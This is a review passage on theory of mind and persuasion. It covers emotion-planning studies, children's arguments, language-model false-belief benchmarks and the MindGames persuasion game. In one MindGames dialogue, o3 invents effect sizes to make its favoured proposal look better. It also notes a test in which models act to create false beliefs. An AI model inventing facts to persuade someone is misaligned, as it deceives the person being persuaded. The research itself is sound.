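Planners often care about how a person will feel as well as what she will do. Chen, Houlihan and colleagues studied this in *Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind* (2024), using the last round of the television game show *Golden Balls*. Two players secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

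The researchers already had a model of how observers predict the players' feelings, from Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*. It works in three steps. It first infers from a player's choice what he probably wanted and what he expected his opponent to do, including how much he cared about money, fairness and his reputation. It then compares the outcome with those wants and expectations, and finally converts the comparison into intensities for 20 emotions, such as guilt, envy and relief. Its designers built it only to predict. Chen and colleagues turned it into a planner by adding one rule:

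P(I) ∝ exp(β · E[e | I])

Here I is an intervention, meaning a particular setting of the players' choices and the jackpot, and E[e | I] is how intensely the model expects the player to feel the target emotion in that setting. The formula is the softmax rule from Harold's lunch, now applied to the planner's choice. Suppose a player split, his opponent stole, and a participant wants the player to feel grateful. The model might predict a gratitude of 0.7 if the opponent had split, and 0.1 if the player had stolen or if nothing changed (these numbers are invented). With β = 5, the planner changes the opponent's choice about 91% of the time.

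In the first experiment, 300 people recruited online saw how a round had ended and had to say what the players should have done differently to make one of them feel more of a given emotion. They could reverse one player's choice or leave both choices unchanged. In the second, 250 people designed a round, setting both players' choices, a high or low jackpot, and whether the game took place on television or anonymously. The researchers fitted β to data from the first experiment and kept it fixed for the second.

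The researchers compared the full model with two simpler ones, one that considered only money won or lost and one that ignored which emotion the participant was aiming for. The table gives each model's correlation with people's choices. The last column gives the divergence between each model's choices and people's choices in the second experiment, where 0 would be a perfect match. The figures for that experiment cover only the players' choices to split or steal.

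| Model | Correlation, first experiment | Correlation, second experiment | Divergence, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.049 |
| Money only | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Ignores the emotion | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The two simpler models rank differently on the two measures, but the full model is clearly best on both. The model that ignored the emotion even had an unfair advantage in the second experiment, because the researchers set its probabilities from the choices people made there. It is impressive that a model built for prediction did this well at a task it was not designed for.

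The model did worse at predicting which jackpot people would choose. People almost always chose the large one, but for several emotions the model gave the two sizes nearly equal probability. If it predicts an intensity of 0.72 with a large jackpot and 0.70 with a small one, then with β = 5 it picks the large one only about 52% of the time. People may simply take the better option however small the difference, or they may follow a rule of thumb that more money means stronger feelings. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the error comes from the model's emotion predictions or from its rule for choosing. They did not try to predict people's choices between television and anonymity, because the original model covered only the televised game.

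The good fit doesn't show that people reasoned about beliefs and desires when planning. The planning rule uses only the predicted emotions, so a predictor that doesn't represent beliefs or desires could in theory have produced the same results, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest asking people to change a player's beliefs or desires directly, which a planner could not do without representing them.

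Another problem is that the model treats an altered round as if somebody had observed it. When a participant changes a player's choice from steal to split, the model infers more generous motives and predicts the player's feelings from them. But in Pearl's sense of an intervention, imposing a choice on a player reveals nothing about his motives, so the model should keep the motives it inferred from his original choice. The participants may well have imagined a different sort of player too, since they were asked what the players should have done. If so, they were finding a situation in which someone would feel guilty, which is not quite the same as working out how to make this particular player feel guilty.

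In both studies, people's choices had no actual effect on the monkeys or contestants, so the researchers could compare those choices with a model's but could not measure whether the choices would have worked.

### Children's arguments

In a study by Bartsch and London (2000), children aged four to twelve picked the best argument for a character who wanted a parent to buy a pet or a toy. Kołodziejczyk (2012), in *Korzystanie z informacji o przekonaniach w tworzeniu argumentu perswazyjnego* (*Using information about beliefs in creating a persuasive argument*), summarises the series of studies that began with it. From about the age of six, children gradually begin to fit their arguments to what the listener believes.

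Kołodziejczyk used the same kind of story with Polish children. In one story, Basia wants a dog. Her father thinks it will ruin the furniture, and her mother thinks it will make too much noise. The child had to say what Basia should tell each parent, and scored a point for addressing that parent's worry. In some stories the child made up the argument, and in others the child chose between two. The table shows the share of available points that 165 children earned in the first of two studies.

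| Age | Made up an argument | Chose between two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 62% |
| 5 | 52% | 78% |
| 6 | 57% | 81% |
| 7 | 81% | 85% |
| 8 | 67% | 80% |

The dip at eight may be chance, since each group had only 31 to 36 children. The gap at four is much larger. Guessing would earn 50% in the second column, so four-year-olds did a little better than guessing when they chose between two arguments, but they rarely came up with a suitable one themselves. The pattern was the same in a second study of 88 children aged four to six, where the four-year-olds earned 20% of the points for their own arguments and 74% for their choices.

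Children could also have chosen correctly by matching words. When Basia's father worries about the furniture, the choice is between saying that the dog certainly won't ruin the furniture and saying that it is very well behaved. A child who picks whichever option mentions furniture scores a point. Making up an argument is harder than choosing one, but a child who has learned to deny whatever her parent has just said would do well at that too. The scoring did not consider whether a bare denial would reassure the parent.

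The age at which children succeed at persuasion depends heavily on what the researcher counts as success. In a 1976 study of persuasion as a form of role-taking, Clark and Delia concluded that children respond to what the other person says only from about nine to eleven, and consider what that person stands to gain only after twelve. Kołodziejczyk used a much lower standard, and about half of the five-year-olds' own arguments met it.

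If persuasion draws on theory of mind, children who do better on standard tests of it should also argue better. Kołodziejczyk found this in two studies. After controlling for age, scores on false-belief tasks correlated with persuasion scores at 0.32 in the first study and at 0.50 in the second, which used a wider range of tests. Accounts of a 2007 follow-up by Bartsch and colleagues conflict. Kołodziejczyk writes that it found no such link, and that children who understood false beliefs often ignored the listener's doubts when they chose an argument. *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* (Barajas, Linero and Alarcón, 2022) reports that it did find a link. Even a reliable correlation would be hard to interpret, because children with better language skills might do well on both kinds of task, and Kołodziejczyk controlled only for age.

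Children get less help in an unscripted conversation than when they choose between two ready-made arguments. In *Nimble negotiators*, Peterson and colleagues (2018) studied unscripted persuasive conversations with 167 children aged three to twelve, some of them deaf or autistic. Older children gave richer and more informative arguments. According to Barajas and colleagues, children who better understood that people can hide their feelings also produced a wider variety of arguments.

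Barajas and colleagues got a similar result from 143 children, who had up to three attempts to talk a friend's mother into giving them the last slice of cake. Scores on tasks about emotions predicted how well the children argued, but scores on false beliefs and social blunders did not. The scoring may partly explain this, because it favoured arguments that focused on the listener and on a mental benefit, such as "you are an excellent cook". The story doesn't mention what the mother believes or wants, so a child could earn high marks with a compliment that works on most people.

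That child may simply have learned that compliments lead to cake, which Ho and colleagues would call a habit. Habit is hard to rule out when children argue about pets and treats, because they have probably done so many times at home. MindGames makes habit a less likely explanation because the listener's beliefs and values vary from round to round. Moore and colleagues tested both adults and language models on it.

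## Question-and-answer tests of language models

Before anyone asked language models to change a listener's mind, researchers tested them on attribution, with questions about characters in stories.

### False-belief stories

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave 11 models 40 false-belief tasks, newly written so that the models could not have memorised them. Half follow the plot of Sally's marble. In the other half, a container has a misleading label. For example, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn. She can't see inside, and the label she reads says "chocolate". The model then completes a sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, where the right answer is "popcorn", and another in which she phones a friend to say what she has found, where the right answer is "chocolate".

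A model could pass this test by assuming that characters in such stories are always wrong. Kosinski therefore added three versions of each story in which the character's belief is true, for example because Sam looks inside the bag. He then swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four versions. To solve one task, a model had to complete all 16 sentences correctly. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-old children in past studies, though most of those studies used less strict scoring. A GPT-3 model from November 2022 solved 20%, down from 90% in the first version of Kosinski's study, mostly because of the added true-belief stories.

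The strict scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models. If a model gets each sentence right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it solves 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of the tasks. At 98% accuracy per sentence, it solves about 72%.

Kosinski suggested that an ability like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language. In their reply, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed that researchers also test associative learning as an explanation, as they do with animals.

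Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, had already responded to the first version of the study. He altered two of the stories in ways that should have changed the answer, and gave them to GPT-3.5. When the bag was transparent, the model still gave a probability of 95% that Sam believes it is full of chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the other story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99% that Mark himself thinks the cat is in the basket. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. With the transparent bag, the model gave popcorn a higher probability than chocolate when the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating, but adding a space to the story apparently switched the answer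 back to chocolate.

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplication problems correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small ones. Kosinski replies that a few failures on two stories out of 40 are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds, and that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency.

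Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story in small steps. They concluded that models often fail because they do not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. In the Bayesian model of Baker and colleagues, this is an error about the percept, which comes before any reasoning about belief. A planner that made the same error would waste its turn telling Sam what she can already see, even if the error is arguably not a failure of theory of mind.

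Later models did better. GPT-4 passed most of Kosinski's true-belief stories, several of which resemble Ullman's alterations. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 models matched or beat a sample of 1,907 people at identifying false beliefs and indirect requests, but struggled to detect faux pas. Ullman had expected such progress and argued in advance that it would not settle whether models have theory of mind, because companies can train a model on any published test items, and people are entitled to consider how a machine produces its answers as well as the answers themselves.

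### Stating a belief and using it

A planner has to use what it infers about somebody's beliefs. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this ability with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each model had to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows 5 of the 21 models, including some added after 2024.

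| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o scored far below 50% on the last question, so it was not guessing. It usually judged people like Mary as if they knew what the reader knows. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When prompted to reason step by step, it gave the same answer, on the grounds that helping to carry the box would put the neighbour at risk.

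The models did much better when the researchers put each model's own answer about the character's awareness back into the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour questions and from 25% to 84% on judgment questions, while GPT-4o rose to 83% and 42%. These models could often use the belief once the prompt stated it. But a planner has to notice without help that a belief matters, as Grace had to when Harold didn't know where the truck was.

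The near-perfect scores for awareness are less impressive than they look, because the main character is unaware in every story and a model that always answered "no" to the awareness question would score 100%. A version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters scored 92% on this question, while a version with three billion scored 62%. The smaller model is unlikely to have understood the stories better. Kosinski's true-belief stories guard against this problem, but SimpleToM's main questions have no equivalent. The gap between stating a belief and using it is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests, though the low scores for behaviour and judgment still need explaining.

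### What a test should match

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree about these results partly because some want to know whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others want to know whether it reaches them by the same computation. A table of products can contain the same answers that a person gets by long multiplication, but only the person can multiply numbers that aren't in the table. Similarly, an engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass a well-known test of whether animals recognise themselves in a mirror, but we would learn nothing from this about self-recognition in robots or animals.

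Hu and colleagues think tests should examine the computation a model uses to reach its answers. This is hard because researchers have to infer the computation from the answers, and a model can be right or wrong for irrelevant reasons. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. A company may also train its model on the items it failed, which adds memorized answers without changing the model's method. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models that anyone can download and that stay fixed.

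However, altered stories are often harder than the originals. Hu and colleagues note that in the study by Strachan and colleagues, people also did worse on altered stories, although the models did even worse. Odd details can also mislead. If a story mentions that Sam can't taste what is in the transparent bag, a reader may wonder why the writer included this and conclude that Sam must be relying on the label.

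Whether a language model computes the way humans do matters less for planning, because an unfamiliar causal model could answer questions about interventions as accurately as the human one. A test can therefore look for the properties that any causal model must have to answer them correctly.

### ContainerWorld and MovieWorld

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) names three properties of a theory of mind. A theory of mind is coherent if it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict actions. It is abstract if it applies the same principles to situations that differ only on the surface. It is consistent if its predictions from mental states to actions agree with its inferences from actions to mental states.

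To test for coherence, the researchers invented ContainerWorld. Jason stands in the corner of a room beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside but has a belief about what each one holds. He likes apples, oranges or both, and he will go to one container and take something from it. Nine possible pairs of contents, nine pairs of beliefs and three sets of desires give 243 combinations. The researchers described every one to GPT-4o, asked which container Jason would open, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "box" and "basket".

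The actual contents of the containers should not affect the answer, which leaves 27 combinations of belief and desire. Jason should cross the room only if he believes that the box has nothing he likes and the basket has something he likes. This is true in 4 of the 27 combinations. In two of them, he likes only apples, thinks the box holds only oranges, and thinks the basket holds either apples or both fruits. The other two are the same with the fruits reversed. In the remaining 23 combinations (85%), he should open the box.

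Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with six sets of rules, one that used beliefs, desires and costs and five that each left something out. The answers agreed best with the full set. They agreed less with the rule "always open the box", even though that rule is right 85% of the time, so GPT-4o must have correctly chosen the basket for Jason in at least some cases. The researchers accept this as evidence of coherence.

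They then translated every combination into a second world. In MovieWorld, the character is at a foreign film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Both films last two hours, so he can see only one. Each is an action film, a romance or a mix of the two, but he doesn't speak the language and has to rely on his beliefs about the genres. Waiting for a film replaces the walking in the first world. If a model has an abstract theory of mind, its answers in one world should predict its answers in the other almost perfectly. The researchers also reversed the questions, giving GPT-4o the character's action and asking for his beliefs, his desires or both.

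| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the worlds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

A correlation of 0.48 is possible even if GPT-4o's predictions differed in only a few cases. Suppose it had answered all 27 combinations correctly in ContainerWorld, but in MovieWorld had identified only one of the four in which the character should choose the costlier option. The two sets of answers would agree in 24 of the 27 cases but correlate at only 0.47. The low figure is still fair, because those four cases are the only ones in which knowing the character's mind changes the prediction. A planner that got them wrong could not identify when correcting a belief could make a difference.

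The figure for desires is harder to interpret. Jason reveals little about what he likes when he opens the nearer box, because he would do so in 23 of the 27 combinations. An observer must then rely on what people generally like, and tastes in fruit may differ from tastes in films. Even a perfect Bayesian could therefore reach different conclusions in the two worlds. The action predictions don't have this problem, because the researchers stated the beliefs and desires. The predictions might still differ between the worlds if waiting an extra 85 minutes is a much greater burden than walking 50 steps.

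GPT-4o could also have had a separate causal model for each kind of situation, such as one that worked for fruit but not for films. The third study tested this by checking for consistency within each world in two ways. First, the researchers applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's predictions of actions to calculate what it should infer from an action, as Grace did when Harold set off north, and compared the result with what it actually inferred. Second, they gave GPT-4o the mental states it had inferred and had it predict the action. For example, if Jason likes only apples and walks to the basket, GPT-4o might infer that he thinks the box holds oranges. Given that belief, it should predict that he walks to the basket. If it had inferred that he thinks the box holds apples, it should predict that he opens the box, which contradicts what he did.

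The second check is more lenient because it accepts any mental state that would lead to the action, however likely GPT-4o rates that state beforehand. On both checks and in both worlds, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement that the researchers required. They conclude that its predictions of actions are unrelated to its inferences about mental states. The result doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it shows only that the two don't fully agree. But even partial disagreement would make planning less reliable. If Grace had used one theory to infer Harold's beliefs and another to predict his responses, she could have chosen a remark suited to beliefs that would never have led him to walk north.

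### What "thinks" does to the answer

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) followed much of the advice from Hu and colleagues. They tested 17 models whose weights anyone can download on 16 versions of each of 12 basic stories in which someone moves an object, for a total of 192. In half of the versions, the main character is away when the object moves, and in the other half she sees it happen. Half end with words such as "she thinks the book is in the", and half with "she goes to get the book from the". The remaining differences balance the order in which the two places appear, so a model can't score well by always naming the last one.

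Changing "goes to get" to "thinks" raised accuracy when the character's belief was false and lowered it when her belief was true, though the change should make no difference. The table shows this for the OLMo 2 family of models at the end of the first stage of training. OLMo 2's training data is public, which let the researchers confirm that it did not include these stories.

| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
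|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

With the word "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model gave much the same answer whether or not the character had watched the object move. Its accuracy was therefore excellent on false-belief stories but only 56% when averaged over both kinds of story, barely better than guessing. Across the whole sample, larger models did better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones.

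Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learned this from ordinary usage. Someone who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went", so "Alex thinks" hints that Alex may be wrong. To test this explanation, the researchers recorded a model's internal activity on pairs of stories that differed only in this wording, then added the difference to the model's activity while it read a "goes to get" version. Accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones, as if "thinks" had been in the story. Subtracting the difference mostly had the opposite effect.

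This is strong evidence that the word itself drives the answers, because the researchers changed a suspected cause and saw the expected effect. The models may still have a theory of mind. Kouwenhoven and colleagues consider it possible that an association with "thinks" interferes with, and sometimes helps, genuine reasoning about beliefs. They also cite evidence that the word affects people similarly. Still, a model with this association might try to correct people who aren't mistaken.

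### Beliefs that change during a conversation

Each question about these stories concerns a single moment. In a long conversation, a persuader also has to remember what the listener believed earlier, or it can't tell whether its last argument changed that belief. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested this kind of memory with 5,794 multiple-choice questions about conversations that a language model had written. In one conversation, Alex wants to book a table for the same day and learns partway through that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The questions ask what Alex believed before, what he believes now, and when he changed his mind.

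Averaged over six models, accuracy was 63.9% for the current belief and 67.5% for the moment of change, but only 27.7% for the earlier belief, where guessing would give 25%. On questions about false beliefs, it was 44.7%. Even the best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, identified the earlier belief only 41% of the time. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did so 12% of the time, well below guessing, which suggests that it was biased toward wrong answers. In the restaurant example, one of the wrong options is Alex's current belief, and a model that always answered with the current belief would choose it.

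Some of the difficulty may come from the questions themselves. Language models wrote the conversations and checked the answers, and the study has no human scores to show how hard the questions are. The study tested only older or small models, so its results are weak evidence of what current systems can remember. The distinction between current and earlier beliefs is still useful, because a false-belief task never requires a model to recall a belief that the character has given up.

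### Newer models and inconsistent people

The same objection applies to Muchovej and colleagues, who tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. They expect other models to perform similarly but did not test any. GPT-4o also lacks the long internal reasoning that newer models do before answering.

The objection is clearly right for plain false-belief stories. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a task designed to detect the curse of knowledge, the tendency to let one's own knowledge influence one's judgment of what others think. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% that the character would look where she believed the object was, and information about the object's real location had no effect on its answer. GPT-4o's answers were erratic. It gave the right container a probability of 43% in one condition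 and about 77% in others. If anything, GPT-5's probability was too high, since real people sometimes look in the wrong place for no good reason.

In SimpleToM, GPT-5 did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at predicting behaviour, and it scored below 50% on judgment. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview, which also reason before answering, did considerably better on both. In the study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, training for reasoning raised average accuracy but made the effect of "thinks" stronger. Newer models have largely solved the classic task, but this does not show that they would pass in MovieWorld.

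People are inconsistent too. They do worse on altered stories and are prone to the curse of knowledge. If a theory of mind had to give near-perfect correlations across two worlds, many people might not have one. Muchovej and colleagues chose not to use human performance as the standard, so that a model with an unusual theory of mind could still pass. As a result, we can't tell how far below human performance 0.48 is. Gu and colleagues do report that people are more consistent than models across the questions in SimpleToM. Repeating ContainerWorld with small changes, such as replacing apples with pears, would also help. If GPT-4o's answers changed nearly as much as they did in MovieWorld, the problem would be a general sensitivity to wording more than a failure to carry a theory from one domain to another.

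### From predicting to choosing

ContainerWorld comes closer to planning than the other tests. It covers every combination of Jason's beliefs and desires, so the predictions include what he would do if somebody changed one of them and left the rest alone. If he likes only apples and believes that both containers hold apples, he will go to the box because it is nearer. A planner who wants him to go to the basket instead won't succeed by telling him that it holds apples, which he already believes, but can succeed by telling him that the box holds only oranges. A planner that could predict his behaviour in every combination could find this remark by trying each change in turn.

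GPT-4o never had to do that search. A model could answer all 243 questions correctly and still not think of changing Jason's belief about the box when the goal concerned the basket. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than people in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), where models must act to bring about false beliefs, although false-belief stories had been easy for leading models for years.

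A model that is poor at attributing mental states could still influence others, since it may have learned from its training text which remarks tend to persuade people. GPT-4o's results are evidence against it having a unified causal model of minds, but they don't measure how often it would persuade someone in a conversation.

The question-and-answer format can test whether a model can choose an intervention. Wu and colleagues asked children which plan would move a monkey, and a researcher could similarly ask a model which remark would send Jason to the basket. But such a question doesn't test elicitation if the prompt lists everything Jason believes and wants. This is one reason to use conversations, or games like those in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* by Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), where a player has to work out the opponent's strategy from its moves.

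## Persuading a programmed rational target

In 2025, Moore and colleagues introduced MindGames, a persuasion game that tests elicitation and disclosure together in a conversation with a program. They gave it to 124 people and five language models. In 2026, Moore and colleagues added o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. *The MindGames Challenge*, in which language-model agents play several social games, is a separate project.

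### The rules

A persuader and a target discuss three proposals in one of five scenarios, which include AI policy, the development of the Moon and whether a school should stop serving meat. In the AI scenario, each proposal would increase, decrease or not affect safety, development speed and public trust, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them. The persuader can send eight messages of up to 300 characters each to get the target to choose a particular proposal.

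The target is a program that holds a value for each attribute: +1 if it likes the attribute, −1 if it dislikes it and 0 if it is indifferent. To score a proposal, it multiplies each effect it knows about by the value of the affected attribute and adds the results. Effects it doesn't know about count as zero. It prefers the proposal with the highest score, and if several tie, it keeps the one of them it preferred first.

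GPT-4o labels the facts and questions in each message, and the program replies from a script. It repeats the facts and answers the questions truthfully. If a message contains neither, it replies that it is a perfectly rational agent and will answer questions about what it knows or likes. It volunteers no information about itself and does not reason about why the persuader might omit something. The rules forbid false facts, and rhetoric has no effect on the scores, so a persuader can succeed only by choosing which true facts to disclose.

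The persuader's screen lists the target's knowledge and values only in the Revealed condition. The target's values and missing facts change from game to game, so no single argument will always work. For example, praising a policy for speeding up AI would dissuade a target that dislikes speed.

The researchers used software to generate games that meet three conditions. The target starts out preferring a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. If it knew all the facts, it would choose another proposal that the persuader doesn't want either. But if it learns only two particular facts, it chooses the persuader's proposal.

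### A worked game

Suppose the target values safety, speed and trust equally, at +1 each, and the persuader wants it to choose proposal A. The table shows each proposal's effects and marks the four facts the target lacks. It also gives the target's scores for the proposals at the start, after it learns A's effect on speed and C's effect on safety, and when it knows all nine facts.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at start | Score after two facts | Score with all facts |
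|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (lacks) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (lacks) | +1 (lacks) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (lacks) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts with C, the only proposal it knows anything good about. If the persuader says only that A would increase speed, A ties with C and the target stays with C. If the persuader says only that C would reduce safety, all three proposals score 0 and the target still stays with C. The target switches to A only when it learns both facts. But if the persuader also mentions both of B's advantages, the target switches to B, and the persuader can't move it back to A because it already knows everything.

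A persuader in the Hidden condition can't see any of this. If the target disliked speed, the fact about A that helps to win this game would count against A. Asking is very useful because the target always answers truthfully, and each question uses only one of eight messages. Asking "What do you like and dislike?" and "What do you know about the proposals?" would turn a Hidden game into a Revealed one with six messages left.

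### What luck can achieve

A persuader would succeed by luck much less than a third of the time, even though there are only three proposals, because the target chooses something else both when it hears nothing and when it hears everything. Moore and colleagues therefore calculated how often a persuader would win by stating facts at random, possibly repeating some. Of the nine facts, the persuader must state two and avoid two others, and the target already knows the remaining five.

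A random fact has a 7/9 chance of not being fatal, so a persuader who states n of them avoids both fatal facts with probability (7/9)ⁿ. In that case, all n facts come from the remaining seven. The chance that a particular necessary fact never comes up is (6/7)ⁿ, and the chance that neither comes up is (5/7)ⁿ. Subtracting (6/7)ⁿ from 1 once for each necessary fact counts the cases where both are missing twice, so (5/7)ⁿ has to be added back:

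P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

This is 2.5% for two facts, 6.6% for four, 7.5% for six and 3.4% for twelve. It is lower at both ends because too few facts can leave out a necessary one and too many can include one that ruins the attempt. The researchers rounded the highest figure, 7.5%, up to 10% for their statistical tests of this experiment.

The formula is a little too strict for the game above, because it assumes that the persuader loses by revealing either fact about B. Revealing only one of them would make B tie with A, and a target that had already switched to A would stay there. A persuader that states six random facts one at a time has a 12% to 16% chance of winning that game, depending on how the program breaks a tie between two proposals when it has not previously preferred either. The right baseline may therefore vary between games, and 10% may be less generous than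 it seems.

### How people and models did

Moore and colleagues recruited the 124 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each person played up to five games, for a total of 202 in the Hidden condition and 199 in the Revealed condition, and earned an extra dollar for each win. The models played about 200 games in each condition. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

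| Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | about 18% | 78% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model that predates o3. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won about 70% of its Revealed games. GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, which don't reason at length before answering, won 20% or less of theirs. In the Hidden condition, all five models from 2025 did about equally badly.

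The 18% figure for o1-preview comes from the 2025 paper's statement that people scored 11 points higher. Elsewhere the paper gives 20%, and its figure for the gain from Hidden to Revealed implies 10%. At 18%, o1-preview would have won 36 of 200 games, compared with the 20 expected from a 10% baseline. That would be unlikely to happen by chance if the games were independent. But the researchers' test allowed for differences between the scenarios and found no significant difference from 10%. It is therefore less certain for o1-preview than for o3 that the model did no better than chance.

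People averaged 29% in the Hidden condition, clearly better than chance, but some won every game they played and others never won. Moore and colleagues suspect that many people had trouble reading and understanding the instructions, which is plausible because the game has up to seventeen pieces of information to keep track of. The result is good evidence that some adults can do the task, but weaker evidence about adults in general.

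Surprisingly, people did no better when the answers were on the screen. Their success rate was seven points lower, which could be due to chance. The two groups of games also took place at different times, because the researchers had to rerun the Revealed condition after an error. But even if the true rates are equal, people apparently got no benefit from information that should have saved them several messages, and many still asked the target what it liked.

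### Asking and telling

The 2026 paper reports how many questions each persuader asked about the target's knowledge and values, and how many facts each disclosed. Its human data come from the 2025 experiment.

| Persuader and condition | Questions per game | Facts disclosed per game |
|---|---|---|
| People, Hidden | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People, Revealed | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| o3, Hidden | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| o3, Revealed | 3.3 | 4.0 |

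If questions were counted as in the 2025 paper, a broad question counted once for each thing it asked about, so 6.1 questions may mean only two or three messages.

Under the formula for random disclosure, a persuader who stated five random facts would win about 7.4% of the time. On average, o3 disclosed 5.3 facts and won 6% of the time, so its choice of facts was apparently no better than random. Two or three random facts would win between 2.5% and 5% of the time, but people who disclosed about that many won 29%, so they must have picked their facts with some care.

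In one published dialogue, a person who won a Hidden game began by asking which proposal the target preferred and what it liked and disliked. The target preferred B and disliked all three attributes. The person pointed out that A would reduce public trust while B would increase it, which produced a tie, and then added that B would also speed up development. The target switched to A.

In a Hidden game that o3 lost, it argued in its first three messages that proposal A would speed up progress and build public trust. It waited until its fourth message to ask whether the target valued these things, and the target disliked both. o3 then disclosed how all three proposals would affect safety and invented sizes for the effects to make A look better, but this didn't help.

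o1-preview won one of its Hidden games without knowing why. It praised A for speeding up development, which the target disliked, but it also happened to mention facts that counted in A's favour. It asked what the target valued only after the target had announced that it now preferred A.

The researchers chose these single games as illustrations, but the averages show a similar pattern. On average, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from 0% after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, as expected if they were using the answers they got. The models' success rate stayed about the same however many messages they sent.

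According to Moore and colleagues, o1-preview made winning impossible by disclosing too much in about an eighth of games in the Hidden condition, and in almost none in the Revealed condition. It failed in roughly four out of five Hidden games, so most of its failures must have had another cause. In those games, the target still lacked a necessary fact, and o1-preview had no good way to tell which one because it seldom asked about everything it needed to know.

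### Changing the instructions

To find out why the models failed, Moore and colleagues gave them four variants of the Hidden condition, with 20 games of each.

In the first variant, a scientist has to get an experiment approved by an automated screening system, and the prompt avoids words such as "think" and "believe". The second prompt includes a hint that the persuader might ask about the target's knowledge and preferences, and a statement that the answers will be truthful. The third includes a complete example game in which the persuader asks about everything and then discloses only the necessary facts. The last variant replaces free conversation with a menu, where the model fills in a form to choose what to ask and what to disclose, and may do both in the same turn.

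All four variants led o1-preview to ask about all of the target's knowledge and values in more games, but only two raised its success rate. It won 60% of games after seeing the example and 80% with the menu, compared with 20% under the original instructions. With only 20 games, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 39% to 78% for the example and 58% to 92% for the menu, but both are well above 20%.

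DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu. GPT-4o and the Llama models also asked more questions, and in some variants they asked about everything in every game, but they won no more often than before. They had done badly in the Revealed condition, so it isn't surprising that getting the answers didn't help them.

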